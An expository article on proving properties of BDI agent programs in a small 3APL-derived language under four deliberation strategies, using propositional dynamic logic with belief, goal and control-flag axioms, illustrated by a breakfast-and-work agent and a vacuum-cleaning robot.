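# Verifying agent programs under different deliberation strategies with dynamic logic

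## Agent programs, deliberation and dynamic logic

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent program is a program whose state consists of beliefs, goals and adopted plans, with rules for adopting plans. Programmers use such programs for software that must choose when to do each of its tasks, such as the controller of a cleaning robot. The agent's behaviour also depends on its deliberation strategy, which determines when it adopts a plan and which plan's next step it executes.

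Between 2007 and 2011, Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan at the University of Nottingham, with Mehdi Dastani and John-Jules Meyer at Utrecht University, developed a way to prove what an agent program does under a particular deliberation strategy. They worked with variants of propositional dynamic logic (PDL), a modal logic whose formulas describe what holds after a program has run. In the mature form of the method, a set of axioms represents the strategy, so a programmer can check the same property under a different strategy by replacing the axioms without changing the program.

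### From intentions to programs

The BDI model comes from the philosophy of action. In 1987 Michael Bratman described people as planning agents, who form intentions and act on them instead of constantly reweighing every desire. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, distinguish this philosophical side of the model from its logical side, mainly the work of Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, and from the many programming systems that use its vocabulary. On their account, beliefs are what the agent takes to be true (perhaps wrongly), desires are the states of the world it aims at, and intentions are the desires it has adopted for active pursuit. Intentions must be consistent with one another, although desires may conflict.

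In software, these words name data structures. An agent "believes" that it is raining if the item `raining` is in a set the program keeps, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted but not yet finished. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, was one of the first such systems. AgentSpeak, its extension Jason, and 3APL, the language behind most of the work here, came later. In such languages, the agent has often picked from a library of plans supplied by the programmer instead of working out a plan from scratch. Meneguzzi and de Silva (2013), in *Planning in BDI agents*, attribute this to computational efficiency. The model is still in use, and Agiollo and Omicini report dozens of new frameworks a year that combine it with machine learning.

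An agent program contains planning goal rules, each of which lets the agent adopt a given plan when it has a given goal and certain beliefs. Several rules may apply and several plans may be half finished at the same time. Nothing in the program ranks these rules or plans, so its text, unlike that of an ordinary sequential program, does not fix which step comes next.

One could still treat an agent program as an ordinary program and encode its state in plain propositions, such as u₁ for "the agent believes p" and u₂ for "the agent has p as a goal". Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, in *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, object that this encoding hides how beliefs and goals are related. An agent in these languages cannot have as a goal something it already believes, and that is hard to state as a general law about u₁ and u₂. They write Bp and Gp instead. These operators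 assume no theory of rational belief. If the agent merely looks p up in a list, then Bp is true exactly when p is in the list, even if p follows from other things the agent believes. In a 2012 lecture, *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs*, Alechina similarly criticised existing verification tools for treating beliefs, goals and plans as lists of strings.

### One set of rules, different outcomes

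A small example in *Reasoning about agent deliberation* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2010) shows how much the deliberation strategy matters. An agent is at home, it is raining, and the agent's goals are to have had breakfast and to be at work. Both of its planning goal rules apply only while it believes it is at home.

- The work rule lets it adopt the plan "if it is raining, take the umbrella, otherwise take the sunglasses; then walk to work".
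- The breakfast rule lets it adopt the plan "eat breakfast".

An agent can eat breakfast only at home, and walking to work takes it away from home. Under one deliberation strategy, the agent finishes each plan before it adopts another. Under a second, it repeatedly adopts a plan if it can, then executes one step of every plan it has.

| Strategy | First rule applied | What happens next | Goals reached |
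|---|---|---|---|
| One plan at a time | work | check for rain, take umbrella, walk | work only |
| One plan at a time | breakfast | eat, adopt work plan, check for rain, take umbrella, walk | both |
| One step of every plan | work | check for rain, adopt breakfast plan, take umbrella, eat, walk | both |
| One step of every plan | breakfast | eat, adopt work plan, check for rain, take umbrella, walk | both |

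The agent that executes one plan at a time may miss breakfast, depending on which rule it applies first. The other agent eats breakfast either way, because eating is the first step of the breakfast plan and walking is the third step of the work plan. But it would miss breakfast if the work plan consisted of the single step "walk to work" and it applied the work rule first. It could also miss breakfast if it advanced only one of its plans in each round, because it could adopt the breakfast plan, keep choosing steps of the work plan, and reach the office with a breakfast plan it can no longer execute.

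No strategy is best for every task. Finishing one plan at a time protects sequences of actions that must not be interrupted, but the agent cannot respond to a new goal until the current plan ends. Interleaving the steps of several plans lets the agent handle an urgent task during a long one, but one plan may undo what another needs. PRS left the choice to the programmer, who could write "meta-acts", plans that determine which goals the agent takes up and in what order it executes its other plans. Jason, 3APL, 2APL and Jadex also let developers adjust parts of the strategy.

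Alechina and colleagues think that proving only what holds under every deliberation strategy would leave out most of the interesting properties, especially whether the agent reaches a goal. The breakfast example supports this view, since "the agent ends up fed and at work" holds under a strategy that a developer might well choose, but not under every strategy.

### Programs inside formulas

PDL grew out of work on proving ordinary programs correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic*, Vaughan Pratt developed dynamic logic in 1976 after students in his course suggested the idea, and Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner defined the propositional version in 1979. PDL's models are transition systems, which have a set of states, a record of which propositions are true in each state, and labelled arrows between states. Each label names an atomic program,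 which the logic does not break into smaller parts. An arrow labelled π from x to y means that π, started in x, can finish in y.

The encyclopedia's example has four states and two atomic programs:

```
          π1
    y1 --------> y2    (π1 also leads from y2 back to y2)
    |            |
    | π2         | π2
    v            v
    y3           y4

    p is true in y1 and y2; q is true in y3 and y4
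```

Four constructions build larger programs from the atomic ones.

| Program | Reading | It leads from x to y when |
|---|---|---|
| α;β | sequence: α, then β | α leads from x to some z, and β leads from z to y |
| α∪β | choice: either α or β | α leads from x to y, or β does |
| α* | iteration: α any finite number of times, including zero | a finite chain of α-steps leads from x to y |
| A? | test: go on only if A is true | x and y are the same state, and A is true there |

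A box formula [ρ]φ is true in a state if φ holds at the end of every finished run of ρ from that state. In the diagram:

- [π1∪π2](p∨q) is true in y1, since the two possible runs end in y2, where p holds, and y3, where q holds.
- [π1∪π2]p is false in y1, since the run that uses π2 ends in y3, where p does not hold.

A diamond formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true in a state if at least one finished run of ρ from that state ends with φ true. It is shorthand for ¬[ρ]¬φ.

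- ⟨π1∪π2⟩p is true in y1, since π1 leads to y2.
- ⟨π1*;π2⟩q is true in y1, since zero rounds of π1 followed by π2 lead to y3.

No arrow leaves state y3, so neither π1 nor π2 has a finished run from there. The box formula [π1∪π2]φ is therefore true in y3 for every φ, even a contradiction, which shows that a true box formula does not by itself imply that a run exists. The diamond formula ⟨π1∪π2⟩φ is false in y3 for every φ.

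The familiar control structures of programming are abbreviations:

- **if** A **then** α **else** β is (A?;α) ∪ (¬A?;β)
- **while** A **do** α is (A?;α)*;¬A?

Choice in PDL is nondeterministic, but tests can determine which branch runs. In the umbrella plan, (raining?;take_umbrella) ∪ (¬raining?;take_sunglasses), only one branch can pass its test in any given state. The loop works the same way. Iteration may stop after any number of rounds, but the final ¬A? rules out runs that stop too early, and the A? at the start of each round rules out runs that continue too long. For example, when "while p do π2" runs from y1, it cannot stop immediately because p is true there. One round leads to y3, where p is false, so the loop can end but a second round cannot start, which leaves exactly one finished run.

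When "while p do π1" starts in y1, it moves to y2 and loops there forever, because p is always true. No run finishes, so every box formula about this loop is true in y1 and every diamond formula is false. This illustrates the distinction between partial and total correctness. The formula A→[α]B means that if A holds at the start, then B holds whenever α finishes, but it does not guarantee that α finishes. For a deterministic program, A→⟨α⟩B guarantees both that α finishes and that B then holds, because the program has only one run. An agent that may apply either of two rules is not deterministic, so the diamond formula guarantees only that some run finishes with B true, while possibly many others do not.

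### What it takes to prove a formula

Reasoning in PDL proceeds by taking programs apart. The central axioms are:

- [α;β]A ↔ [α][β]A
- [α∪β]A ↔ [α]A ∧ [β]A
- [α*]A ↔ A ∧ [α][α*]A
- [A?]B ↔ (A→B)

A fifth axiom, A ∧ [α*](A→[α]A) → [α*]A, is induction: if A holds now, and every further round of α preserves it, then A holds after any number of rounds. With the axioms for choice, sequence and test, a claim about an if-statement reduces to claims about its branches:

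[(A?;α) ∪ (¬A?;β)]C ↔ (A→[α]C) ∧ (¬A→[β]C)

A logic for agents adds axioms about the agent's actions and rules, and restricts the class of models to those that fit the agent's program and strategy. How far one can trust and use such a logic depends on three properties. It is *sound* if every formula derivable from the axioms is true in every state of every model in the class. It is *weakly complete* if every formula that is true throughout those models is derivable. It is *decidable* if some algorithm, given any formula, always halts and correctly determines whether the formula is true throughout the models.

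Weak completeness guarantees a proof of every valid formula, but not of everything that follows from an infinite set of premises. The infinite list p, [a]p, [a][a]p and so on implies [a*]p, but no finite part of the list does, so no finite derivation can prove [a*]p from it. This limit matters little for verifying an agent, since the description of the program and its starting state is finite. Plain PDL has all three properties. Its decision problem takes exponential time in the worst case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

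Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2008), in *Reasoning about agent execution strategies*, name two patterns of formula that recur in the agent literature. Let Λ be the agent's set of planning goal rules and ξ(Λ) the PDL program that describes the agent's finished runs. Let φ describe the agent's initial beliefs and goals, and ψ the final beliefs and goals of interest.

- A *safety* property has the form φ → [ξ(Λ)]ψ.
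- A *liveness* property has the form φ → ⟨ξ(Λ)⟩ψ.

"Safety" and "liveness" have different meanings in temporal logic, where a safety property means that nothing bad happens at any moment of any run, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens on every run. The PDL formulas concern only the states in which runs finish, and a diamond formula requires only one run that finishes in a state with the desired property.

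### How the research developed

This line of work starts with a harder problem than the breakfast case, because 3APL lets programmers write plan revision rules, which replace all or the first part of a plan during execution. Van Riemsdijk, de Boer and Meyer (2005), in *Dynamic Logic for Plan Revision in Intelligent Agents*, showed that the law [α;β]A ↔ [α][β]A can fail under such rules, and built a logic that does without it. They had presented the work at a 2004 workshop on computational logic in multi-agent systems. To their knowledge, their logic was the first attempt at a deductive system for such rules, and they left open whether it would be useful in practice.

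Meyer then joined Alechina, Dastani and Logan, and the four at first set plan revision aside. They began with *A Logic of Agent Programs* (2007), which covered SimpleAPL, a fragment of 3APL, under two deliberation strategies. It built the strategy into the translation, so the same agent had a different PDL expression under each strategy. The 2008 paper used one translation for both strategies and put the difference between them in the axioms. The 2010 paper, printed in 2011, extended the method to four strategies. It also credited earlier work that the 2008 paper had not mentioned, a 1997 model of PRS by Mulder, Treur and Fisher in an executable temporal logic, which represented deliberation strategies as sets of rules.

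*Reasoning about plan revision in BDI agent programs* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2011) takes up plan revision again, giving a logic for 3APL agents that revise a plan when it contains an action they cannot execute.

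## A small agent language and four deliberation strategies

SimpleAPL has beliefs, goals, actions, plans and planning goal rules, which is little more than the breakfast example needs. Its parent language, 3APL, already separates an agent's data from its deliberation, so the same program can run under different strategies. *Programming Multi-Agent Systems in 3APL*, by Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Meyer, describes beliefs, goals and plans as data structures, and the deliberation process as a separate set of instructions that manipulates them.

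Full 3APL stores beliefs as a Prolog program, so one line with variables can cover many facts. SimpleAPL has no variables. Alechina and colleagues say this simplifies the presentation, because 3APL assumes finite domains and a programmer could write out every instance, replacing `on(X,Y)` with `on(a,b)`, `on(b,a)` and so on.

### Beliefs, goals and actions

An agent's beliefs are a set of atoms, such as `home` and `raining`. Under the closed-world assumption, the agent believes −p exactly when p is not in the set, so it is never undecided about p. If `raining` is missing because nobody recorded the weather, the agent believes it is not raining and takes its sunglasses.

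Goals are a set of literals, which are atoms or negated atoms. The closed-world assumption does not apply to goals, so the agent has the goal −p only if −p itself is in the set. The agent cannot have a goal that it already believes to be achieved, even a negative one. For example, it may have the goal −home if it believes it is at home, but not if it believes it is already out.

In full 3APL, a single goal can be a conjunction. Dastani and colleagues point out that the agent must make all parts of such a goal true at the same time, whereas it may achieve separate goals at different times. SimpleAPL has only separate goals.

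A belief update action has a precondition and a postcondition, written on either side of its name:

```
{home} walk_work {-home, work}
```

The agent can execute an action if it believes every literal in the precondition. After executing it, the agent adds the positive literals of the postcondition to its beliefs and deletes the atoms that appear there with a minus sign. The language assumes that beliefs are correct and that actions always succeed in the world, so an action can fail only because its precondition is false.

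One action may have several pairs of preconditions and postconditions. In the chapter on theorem proving, Alechina and colleagues use a robot vacuum cleaner whose `suck` action cleans whichever room the robot is in:

```
{room1, battery} suck {clean1, -battery}
{room2, battery} suck {clean2, -battery}
```

At most one of an action's preconditions can hold at a time, so in any state the action either has one possible result or cannot run. The only open choices are which rule the agent applies and which plan it advances.

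### Plans, rules and the running program

A plan is an action, a sequence of two plans, an `if` with an optional `else`, or a `while` loop. The conditions query the agent's beliefs and may use `and` and `or`. A planning goal rule has the form `goal <- belief query | plan`. The agent starts with no plans, so all its plans come from these rules.

The goal part is optional. Without it, the agent reacts to its beliefs alone, as in this rule for the vacuum cleaner:

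```
<- -battery | if room2 then {charge} else {moveR; charge}
```

The breakfast-and-work program in full, with the braces that the grammar requires, is:

```
BeliefUpdates:
  {home} eat_breakfast   {breakfast}
  {home} walk_work       {-home, work}
  {home} take_sunglasses {sunglasses}
  {home} take_umbrella   {umbrella}

Beliefs:
  home, raining

Goals:
  breakfast, work

PG rules:
  r2: breakfast <- home | eat_breakfast
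  r1: work <- home |
        if raining then {take_umbrella}
        else {take_sunglasses};
        walk_work
```

All four actions require `home`, and no action adds `home` to the beliefs. Once the agent has walked to work, it can do nothing else.

### From one configuration to the next

The operational semantics consists of transition rules that determine which configurations can follow a given one. A configuration ⟨σ, γ, Π⟩ contains the agent's beliefs σ, its goals γ and its plan base Π. Each entry in the plan base has the form rᵢ : π, where π is the part of the plan still to be executed and rᵢ is the planning goal rule that produced the plan.

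The transition rule for a successful action, which Alechina and colleagues number (1a), applies when some plan begins with an action α and the agent's beliefs satisfy one of α's preconditions under the closed-world assumption (⊨cwa). The agent may then execute α. Its beliefs change from σ to σ′ and its goals from γ to γ′, and it removes α from the front of the plan. If nothing remains of the plan, the entry disappears from the plan base. A function T computes the new beliefs σ′ from the old ones, where j is the number of the precondition that holds:

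Tⱼ(α,σ) = (σ ∪ {p : p ∈ postⱼ(α)}) \ {p : −p ∈ postⱼ(α)}

(The 2011 paper prints this formula with a bracket in a different place, which would prevent the agent from ever deleting a belief. The sentence beside it describes the version above.)

The new goals are those that the new beliefs do not satisfy:

γ′ = γ \ {φ ∈ γ | σ′ ⊨cwa φ}

Suppose the agent believes `home`, `raining` and `umbrella`, and executes `walk_work`. Its beliefs become `raining`, `umbrella` and `work`, so it drops the goal `work`. If it also had the goal −home, it would drop that goal in the same step, because it no longer believes `home`.

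The other transition rules are as follows.

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (1b) failed action | a plan begins with α, but none of α's preconditions holds | the agent drops the whole plan; beliefs and goals stay the same |
| (2a) `if`, condition true | a plan begins with `if φ then π1 else π2`, and the agent believes φ | π1 replaces the `if`, followed by the rest of the plan |
| (2b) `if`, condition false | the same, but the agent does not believe φ | π2 replaces the `if` |
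| (3a) `while`, condition true | a plan begins with `while φ do π1`, and the agent believes φ | the agent puts one copy of π1 in front of the loop |
| (3b) `while`, condition false | the same, but the agent does not believe φ | the agent removes the loop and keeps the rest of the plan |
| (4) planning goal rule | the agent has the rule's goal, believes its belief query, and has no unfinished plan from that rule | the agent adds the rule's plan to the plan base |

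The last condition of (4) prevents an agent from repeatedly adopting the same plan while its goal is unmet. The condition applies to each rule separately, so two rules for the same goal can both have plans under way.

Under these rules, an agent whose plan fails keeps the goal, and may apply the rule again if the rule's belief query still holds. An agent that achieves a goal early drops the goal but still carries out the rest of the plan, even though those steps no longer serve any purpose.

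Earlier versions of the language treated failure differently. In the 2008 paper, Alechina and colleagues let a plan halt when its next action could not run, but left it in the plan base. An agent that interleaves plans might still resume the halted plan if another plan made the action's precondition true. An agent that finishes one plan before adopting another would be stuck forever, since only its own actions change its beliefs. The chapter on theorem proving, whose version of SimpleAPL also allows tests as separate plan steps, notes that a false test blocks the whole agent in this way under non-interleaved execution. Dropping the failed plan avoids the deadlock but loses a plan that might have become executable later.

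### Four ways to run the rules

The transition rules permit any order of steps, and the *fully interleaved* strategy, (i), adds no restriction. At each point the agent either applies a planning goal rule or executes the next step of any of its plans. Similar interleaving is typical of event-driven languages such as AgentSpeak(L), where an agent may take on a new intention in every cycle and pursue several at once.

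The other three strategies are restrictions of (i). Alechina and colleagues define them with three control actions, before expressing them as axioms:

- `apply_rule(Π, Λ)` adopts the plan of some applicable rule in Λ, and leaves the plan base unchanged if no rule applies.
- `choose_plan(Π)` picks one plan from the plan base.
- `execute_step(Π, πi)` executes the next step of πi, or drops πi if that step cannot run.

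The *non-interleaved* strategy, (ni), finishes each plan before it adopts another:

```
repeat
  Π := apply_rule(Π, Λ)
  πi := choose_plan(Π)
  while (Π != {})
    Π := execute_step(Π, πi)
```

The *alternating* strategy with a single action, (as), applies one rule and then executes one step of one plan:

```
repeat
  Π := apply_rule(Π, Λ)
  πi := choose_plan(Π)
  Π := execute_step(Π, πi)
```

The alternating strategy with multiple actions, (am), applies one rule and then executes one step of every plan:

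```
repeat
  Π := apply_rule(Π, Λ)
  foreach πi in Π
    Π := execute_step(Π, πi)
```

An agent that follows (as) or (am) must adopt a plan in every round where some rule applies. Under (i), it may delay this as long as it has other steps to execute. None of the loops specifies which rule `apply_rule` selects, which plan `choose_plan` picks, or in what order `foreach` goes through the plans. A programmer can redefine `apply_rule` and `choose_plan`, for example to favour urgent goals.

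### The running program under each strategy

Under (ni), the first choice of rule settles everything. If the agent applies r1 first, its configuration changes as follows.

| Step | Beliefs | Goals | Plan base |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | home, raining | breakfast, work | empty |
| apply r1 | home, raining | breakfast, work | r1 : if raining …; walk_work |
| test for rain | home, raining | breakfast, work | r1 : take_umbrella; walk_work |
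| take_umbrella | home, raining, umbrella | breakfast, work | r1 : walk_work |
| walk_work | raining, umbrella, work | breakfast | empty |

The agent could have applied r2 at any point before the last step if the strategy had allowed it. Now the plan base is empty, but r2 requires `home`, which the agent no longer believes, so the goal `breakfast` stays in the goal base permanently. If the agent applies r2 first, it still believes `home` after eating, so r1 remains applicable and the agent achieves both goals.

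One run under (as) that misses breakfast is:

| Round | Rule applied | Step executed | Plan base afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | test for rain | r1 : take_umbrella; walk_work |
| 2 | r2 | take_umbrella | r1 : walk_work, r2 : eat_breakfast |
| 3 | none | walk_work | r2 : eat_breakfast |
| 4 | none | eat_breakfast fails | empty |

In rounds 2 and 3 the agent could have chosen `eat_breakfast` instead, and either choice would have achieved both goals. If it applies r2 in round 1, the breakfast plan is its only plan, so it eats at once.

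Under (am), the agent has no such choice to get wrong:

| Round | Rule applied | Steps executed | Plan base afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | test for rain | r1 : take_umbrella; walk_work |
| 2 | r2 | take_umbrella, eat_breakfast | r1 : walk_work |
| 3 | none | walk_work | empty |

This success depends on the semantic rule that evaluating the condition of an `if` takes a whole step. If the test took no step, the agent would take the umbrella in round 1, and in round 2 it would have to execute both `walk_work` and `eat_breakfast`. Whether it ate would then depend on the order in which `foreach` processed the two plans.

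Under (i), the agent can interleave the four steps of the work sequence (apply r1, test, take umbrella, walk) with the two steps of the breakfast sequence (apply r2, eat) in any way that preserves the order within each sequence. The program is small enough to count every run that continues until no plan remains and no rule applies.

| Strategy | Possible runs | Both goals | Work only |
|---|---|---|---|
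| (i) | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| (ni) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (as) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| (am) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In four of the five unsuccessful runs under (i), the agent adopts the breakfast plan but leaves before eating. In the fifth, it never adopts the plan. A strategy does not specify how likely each choice is, so these counts are not probabilities. An agent that always applied r1 first would miss breakfast every time under (ni).

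The agent reaches work in all fifteen runs, so this much holds under the three restricted strategies too. Only (am) guarantees breakfast as well.

### Why (am) is not always the right choice

It would be a mistake to conclude from the breakfast program that interleaving is safer. One plan may undo what another needs, and the vacuum cleaner shows how this can happen. Logan (2013), in *Multi-Agent Programming*, a set of course slides, gives the rule for cleaning room 1, and the chapter on theorem proving gives its counterpart for room 2:

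```
clean1 <- battery | if room1 then {suck} else {moveL; suck}
clean2 <- battery | if room2 then {suck} else {moveR; suck}
```

The robot starts in room 1 with a charged battery and has both rooms to clean. It also has the recharging rule above. One possible run under (as) begins like this:

| Round | Rule applied | Step executed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean2 | test for room 2 | the clean2 plan becomes moveR; suck |
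| 2 | clean1 | test for room 1 | the clean1 plan becomes suck |
| 3 | none | moveR | the robot is in room 2 |
| 4 | none | suck, from the clean1 plan | room 2 is clean and the battery is flat |
| 5 | recharging | suck, from the clean2 plan | the action fails and the robot drops the plan |

The plan for room 1 has cleaned room 2. Its test was correct in round 2, but another plan moved the robot before the action that relied on the test. The plan then ended without any failure, and room 1 is still dirty.

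This cannot happen under (ni), because no other plan can run between a test and the action that depends on it. Starting with the same rule, the robot moves right and cleans room 2, recharges, then moves left and cleans room 1.

The interference does less harm here than a missed breakfast, since the robot can recharge, go back and apply the clean1 rule again. But it could waste more effort if the robot recharges before executing the leftover `suck` in the clean2 plan, because the robot may then use the new charge on a room that is already clean.

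Under (ni), an urgent task must wait for the current plan to end. This drawback is worst when that plan contains a `while` loop whose condition never becomes false, because the agent then never adopts another plan. Under (as), the agent can adopt another plan, but `choose_plan` may keep selecting the one with the loop. Under (am), every plan advances by one step in each round, so the loop cannot block the urgent task, though it can still interfere with it.

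## Writing a deliberation strategy as axioms

The loops for (ni), (as) and (am) specify what an interpreter does next. To use this information in a proof, we must write it as formulas that state when the agent may apply a rule or execute a step, and what changes when it does. In the 2011 paper, Alechina and colleagues extend PDL with operators for beliefs and goals, and with control flags, which are propositions that record where each plan stands in the deliberation cycle. They then write each strategy as a short list of axioms about the flags.

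### Beliefs and goals as look-ups

The formula Bp is true in a state if p is in the agent's belief base. Gp is true if p is in the goal base, and G−p is true if −p is. Because beliefs obey the closed-world assumption, the logic needs no separate B−p, and "the agent believes it is not raining" is written ¬Braining. Goals need both forms because G−home means that the agent wants to be out, while ¬Ghome means only that being at home is not one of its goals. The operators cannot be nested, so no formula can express what an agent believes about its own goals.

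Most logics of belief instead link each state to a set of possible worlds, and the agent believes φ if φ is true in all of them. Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, object that there is usually no way to extract these links from an actual program. The definition also makes every agent logically omniscient, meaning it believes all tautologies and everything that follows from its beliefs.

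A more concrete version of this semantics links two states of a whole system if the agent's memory is the same in both. Alechina and Logan think this still credits the agent with too much knowledge. Suppose a memory state occurs in only one state of the system, and q is true in the next state. By this definition, the agent knows that q will be true next, even if nothing in its memory is about q.

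They allow that beliefs can reasonably be treated as closed under inference if an agent actually applies inference rules and the process finishes quickly. But a SimpleAPL agent makes no inferences, so a look-up describes its beliefs exactly. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (2025) also grounds its logic in stored beliefs, using belief bases to interpret operators for implicit belief and for several kinds of attraction and repulsion.

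### Actions and control flags

Plan i is the plan that rule rᵢ adds to the plan base. The logic has four kinds of atomic program.

| Atomic program | Event |
|---|---|
| δrᵢ | the agent applies rule rᵢ |
| αᵢ | the agent executes action α as a step of plan i |
| tᵢ(ψ) | the agent evaluates the condition ψ of an `if` or `while` in plan i, and finds it true |
| eᵢ | plan i ends, and its flags become false |

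The index matters when two plans share an action. For example, both of the vacuum cleaner's cleaning plans contain `suck`. The action has the same effect on the robot's beliefs in either plan, but suck₁ advances one plan and suck₂ advances the other.

An ordinary PDL test does not change the state. The tests tᵢ(ψ) are instead atomic programs, because evaluating a condition under (as) and (am) uses up a step, and the state has to record this.

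Each rule has three flags:

- startᵢ is true while plan i is under way.
- stepᵢ is true if the agent has recently executed a step of plan i. What counts as recent depends on the strategy, and (i) and (ni) do not use this flag.
- failᵢ is true if the agent has tried to execute an action of plan i whose preconditions did not hold.

The translated program ξ(Λ) specifies which step of a plan comes next, so no flag is needed to record it. The axioms only describe what would happen if the agent executed a given step. Under (i), for instance, walk_work₁ leads to some state even from the initial state, where the agent has no plans. This causes no problems, because every path that ξ(Λ) describes applies r1 before it uses any step of plan 1.

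### Interleaving and paths with jumps

The language also has an interleaving operator, ρ₁ ∥ ρ₂. A run of ρ₁ ∥ ρ₂ mixes the steps of the two programs but keeps each program's steps in order. For example, (a₁;a₂) ∥ b allows the orders a₁a₂b, a₁ba₂ and ba₁a₂.

Interleaving plans causes a problem for the usual definition of a path. Suppose the agent takes its umbrella, eats breakfast and walks to work, passing through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The work plan, "take the umbrella; walk to work", contributes the steps (s₀,s₁) and (s₂,s₃). These steps do not join up, because eating breakfast moves the agent from s₁ to s₂ between them. Ordinary PDL would not count them as a path of the work plan, so there would be nothing to interleave with the breakfast plan.

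Alechina and colleagues therefore allow a program's paths to contain jumps, and interleaving can fill these gaps. Box and diamond formulas quantify only over "legal" paths, those with no gaps left. Their 2008 paper still required the pieces of a path to join up. Taken literally, that definition excludes every run in which one plan changes the state between two steps of another.

The operator ∥ needs no axioms of its own, because every formula that contains it is equivalent to one without it. The equivalent formula may be doubly exponentially longer.

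### Axioms that all four strategies share

Many of the axioms use the abbreviation ⟨[ρ]⟩φ for ⟨ρ⟩φ ∧ [ρ]φ. It means that ρ can finish and that φ holds whenever it does. On its own, [ρ]φ would also be true if the agent could not execute ρ.

```
A1   Bp → ¬Gp
A2   G−p → Bp
A3   failᵢ ∧ φ → ⟨[uᵢ]⟩(failᵢ ∧ φ)
A4   φ → ⟨[eᵢ]⟩(φ ∧ ¬startᵢ ∧ ¬stepᵢ ∧ ¬failᵢ)
A5   ¬ψ ∧ ¬failᵢ → [tᵢ(ψ)]⊥
```

A1 and A2 rule out goals that the agent already believes are achieved. A4 states that eᵢ makes the three flags of plan i false and changes nothing else. The formula φ stands for any description of what stays the same, which logicians call a frame condition.

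In A5, ψ is a condition on the agent's beliefs and ⊥ is a contradiction, which no state satisfies. So [tᵢ(ψ)]⊥ means that tᵢ(ψ) cannot run. This makes an `if` follow the correct branch. If the agent believes it is raining, t₁(¬raining) cannot run, so the agent cannot reach the step where it takes its sunglasses.

A3 deals with failed plans, and uᵢ stands for any action or test of plan i. In the operational semantics, an agent drops the whole plan when an action cannot run. But a PDL expression describes a plan from beginning to end, with no exit in the middle, so Alechina and colleagues let the agent "consume" the rest of the plan. Once failᵢ is true, each remaining action or test of plan i succeeds without changing anything, until eᵢ clears the flags.

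The vacuum cleaner example shows why this is necessary. Suppose the robot is in room 1 with a flat battery and has adopted the recharging plan, whose remaining steps are `moveR; charge`. Another plan then moves it to room 2. The recharging plan's `moveR` now fails because it requires the robot to be in room 1, so the robot drops the plan and its battery stays flat. In the logic, fail₃ becomes true, charge₃ does nothing, and e₃ ends the plan. If the logic skipped only the failed action, charge₃ would charge the battery, since its own precondition holds.

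A failed plan can always reach its end, even if it contains a loop. Every test in a failed plan succeeds, including the test for leaving the loop, so execution can leave the loop immediately.

The 2008 paper had no fail flag. An action had no transition if its preconditions did not hold. This suited the older version of the language, in which a halted plan stayed in the plan base.

### Two strategies that need only the start flags

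The remaining axioms use some more abbreviations. Let precⱼ(α) and postⱼ(α) be the belief formulas for the j-th precondition of α and the matching postcondition. Let noprec(α) mean that none of α's preconditions holds, and condᵢ that the agent has the goal of rule rᵢ and believes its belief query. The axioms for the fully interleaved strategy, (i), are:

```
A6   precⱼ(α) ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ φ → ⟨[αᵢ]⟩(postⱼ(α) ∧ φ)
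A7   ψ ∧ φ → ⟨[tᵢ(ψ)]⟩φ
A8   noprec(α) ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ φ → ⟨[αᵢ]⟩(failᵢ ∧ φ)
A9   ¬startᵢ ∧ condᵢ ∧ φ → ⟨[δrᵢ]⟩(startᵢ ∧ φ)
A10  startᵢ ∨ ¬condᵢ → [δrᵢ]⊥
```

A6 covers an action that succeeds, and A8 an action that fails. If the agent is at home in the rain and wants breakfast, then A6 with φ = Braining ∧ Gbreakfast gives:

⟨[walk_work₁]⟩(¬Bhome ∧ Bwork ∧ Braining ∧ Gbreakfast)

No separate axiom is needed to drop the goal `work`, because Bwork implies ¬Gwork by A1.

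A9 guarantees that the agent can apply a rule if the rule's conditions hold and its plan is not under way. A10 rules out applying the rule in any other case.

For the non-interleaved strategy, (ni), two axioms replace A9 and A10:

```
A11  (no startⱼ is true) ∧ condᵢ ∧ φ → ⟨[δrᵢ]⟩(startᵢ ∧ φ)
A12  (some startⱼ is true) ∨ ¬condᵢ → [δrᵢ]⊥
```

The agent may now apply a rule only if none of its plans is under way. Nothing else has to change. The agent must finish one plan before adopting the next, even without an explicit axiom for this, because startᵢ stays true and every other rule is blocked until eᵢ.

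### One step, then a rule

Under (as), the agent applies one rule if it can, then executes one step of one plan. The step flags record whether it has executed a step since it last applied a rule. Three abbreviations describe the situation:

- *exec* (x in the paper) means that every step flag is false, so it is time to execute a step.
- *noplans* means that every plan under way has failed, or that there are none.
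- *norules* means that no rule is applicable, since each has its plan under way or lacks its goal or belief condition.

```
A13  precⱼ(α) ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ (exec ∨ norules) ∧ φ
       → ⟨[αᵢ]⟩(stepᵢ ∧ postⱼ(α) ∧ φ)
A14  ψ ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ (exec ∨ norules) ∧ φ
       → ⟨[tᵢ(ψ)]⟩(stepᵢ ∧ φ)
A15  noprec(α) ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ (exec ∨ norules) ∧ φ
       → ⟨[αᵢ]⟩(failᵢ ∧ stepᵢ ∧ φ)
A16  ¬exec ∧ ¬norules ∧ ¬failᵢ → [uᵢ]⊥
A17  ¬startᵢ ∧ condᵢ ∧ (¬exec ∨ noplans) ∧ φ
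       → ⟨[δrᵢ]⟩(startᵢ ∧ exec ∧ φ)
A18  startᵢ ∨ ¬condᵢ ∨ (exec ∧ ¬noplans) → [δrᵢ]⊥
```

A13 to A15 are versions of A6 to A8 that also set stepᵢ. A16 then blocks all further steps while some rule is applicable. When the agent applies a rule, A17 makes every step flag false, which allows the next step and blocks further rules. If no rule is applicable, the agent may keep executing steps. If no plan can continue, it may apply a rule without executing a step first, as it must at the start of a run.

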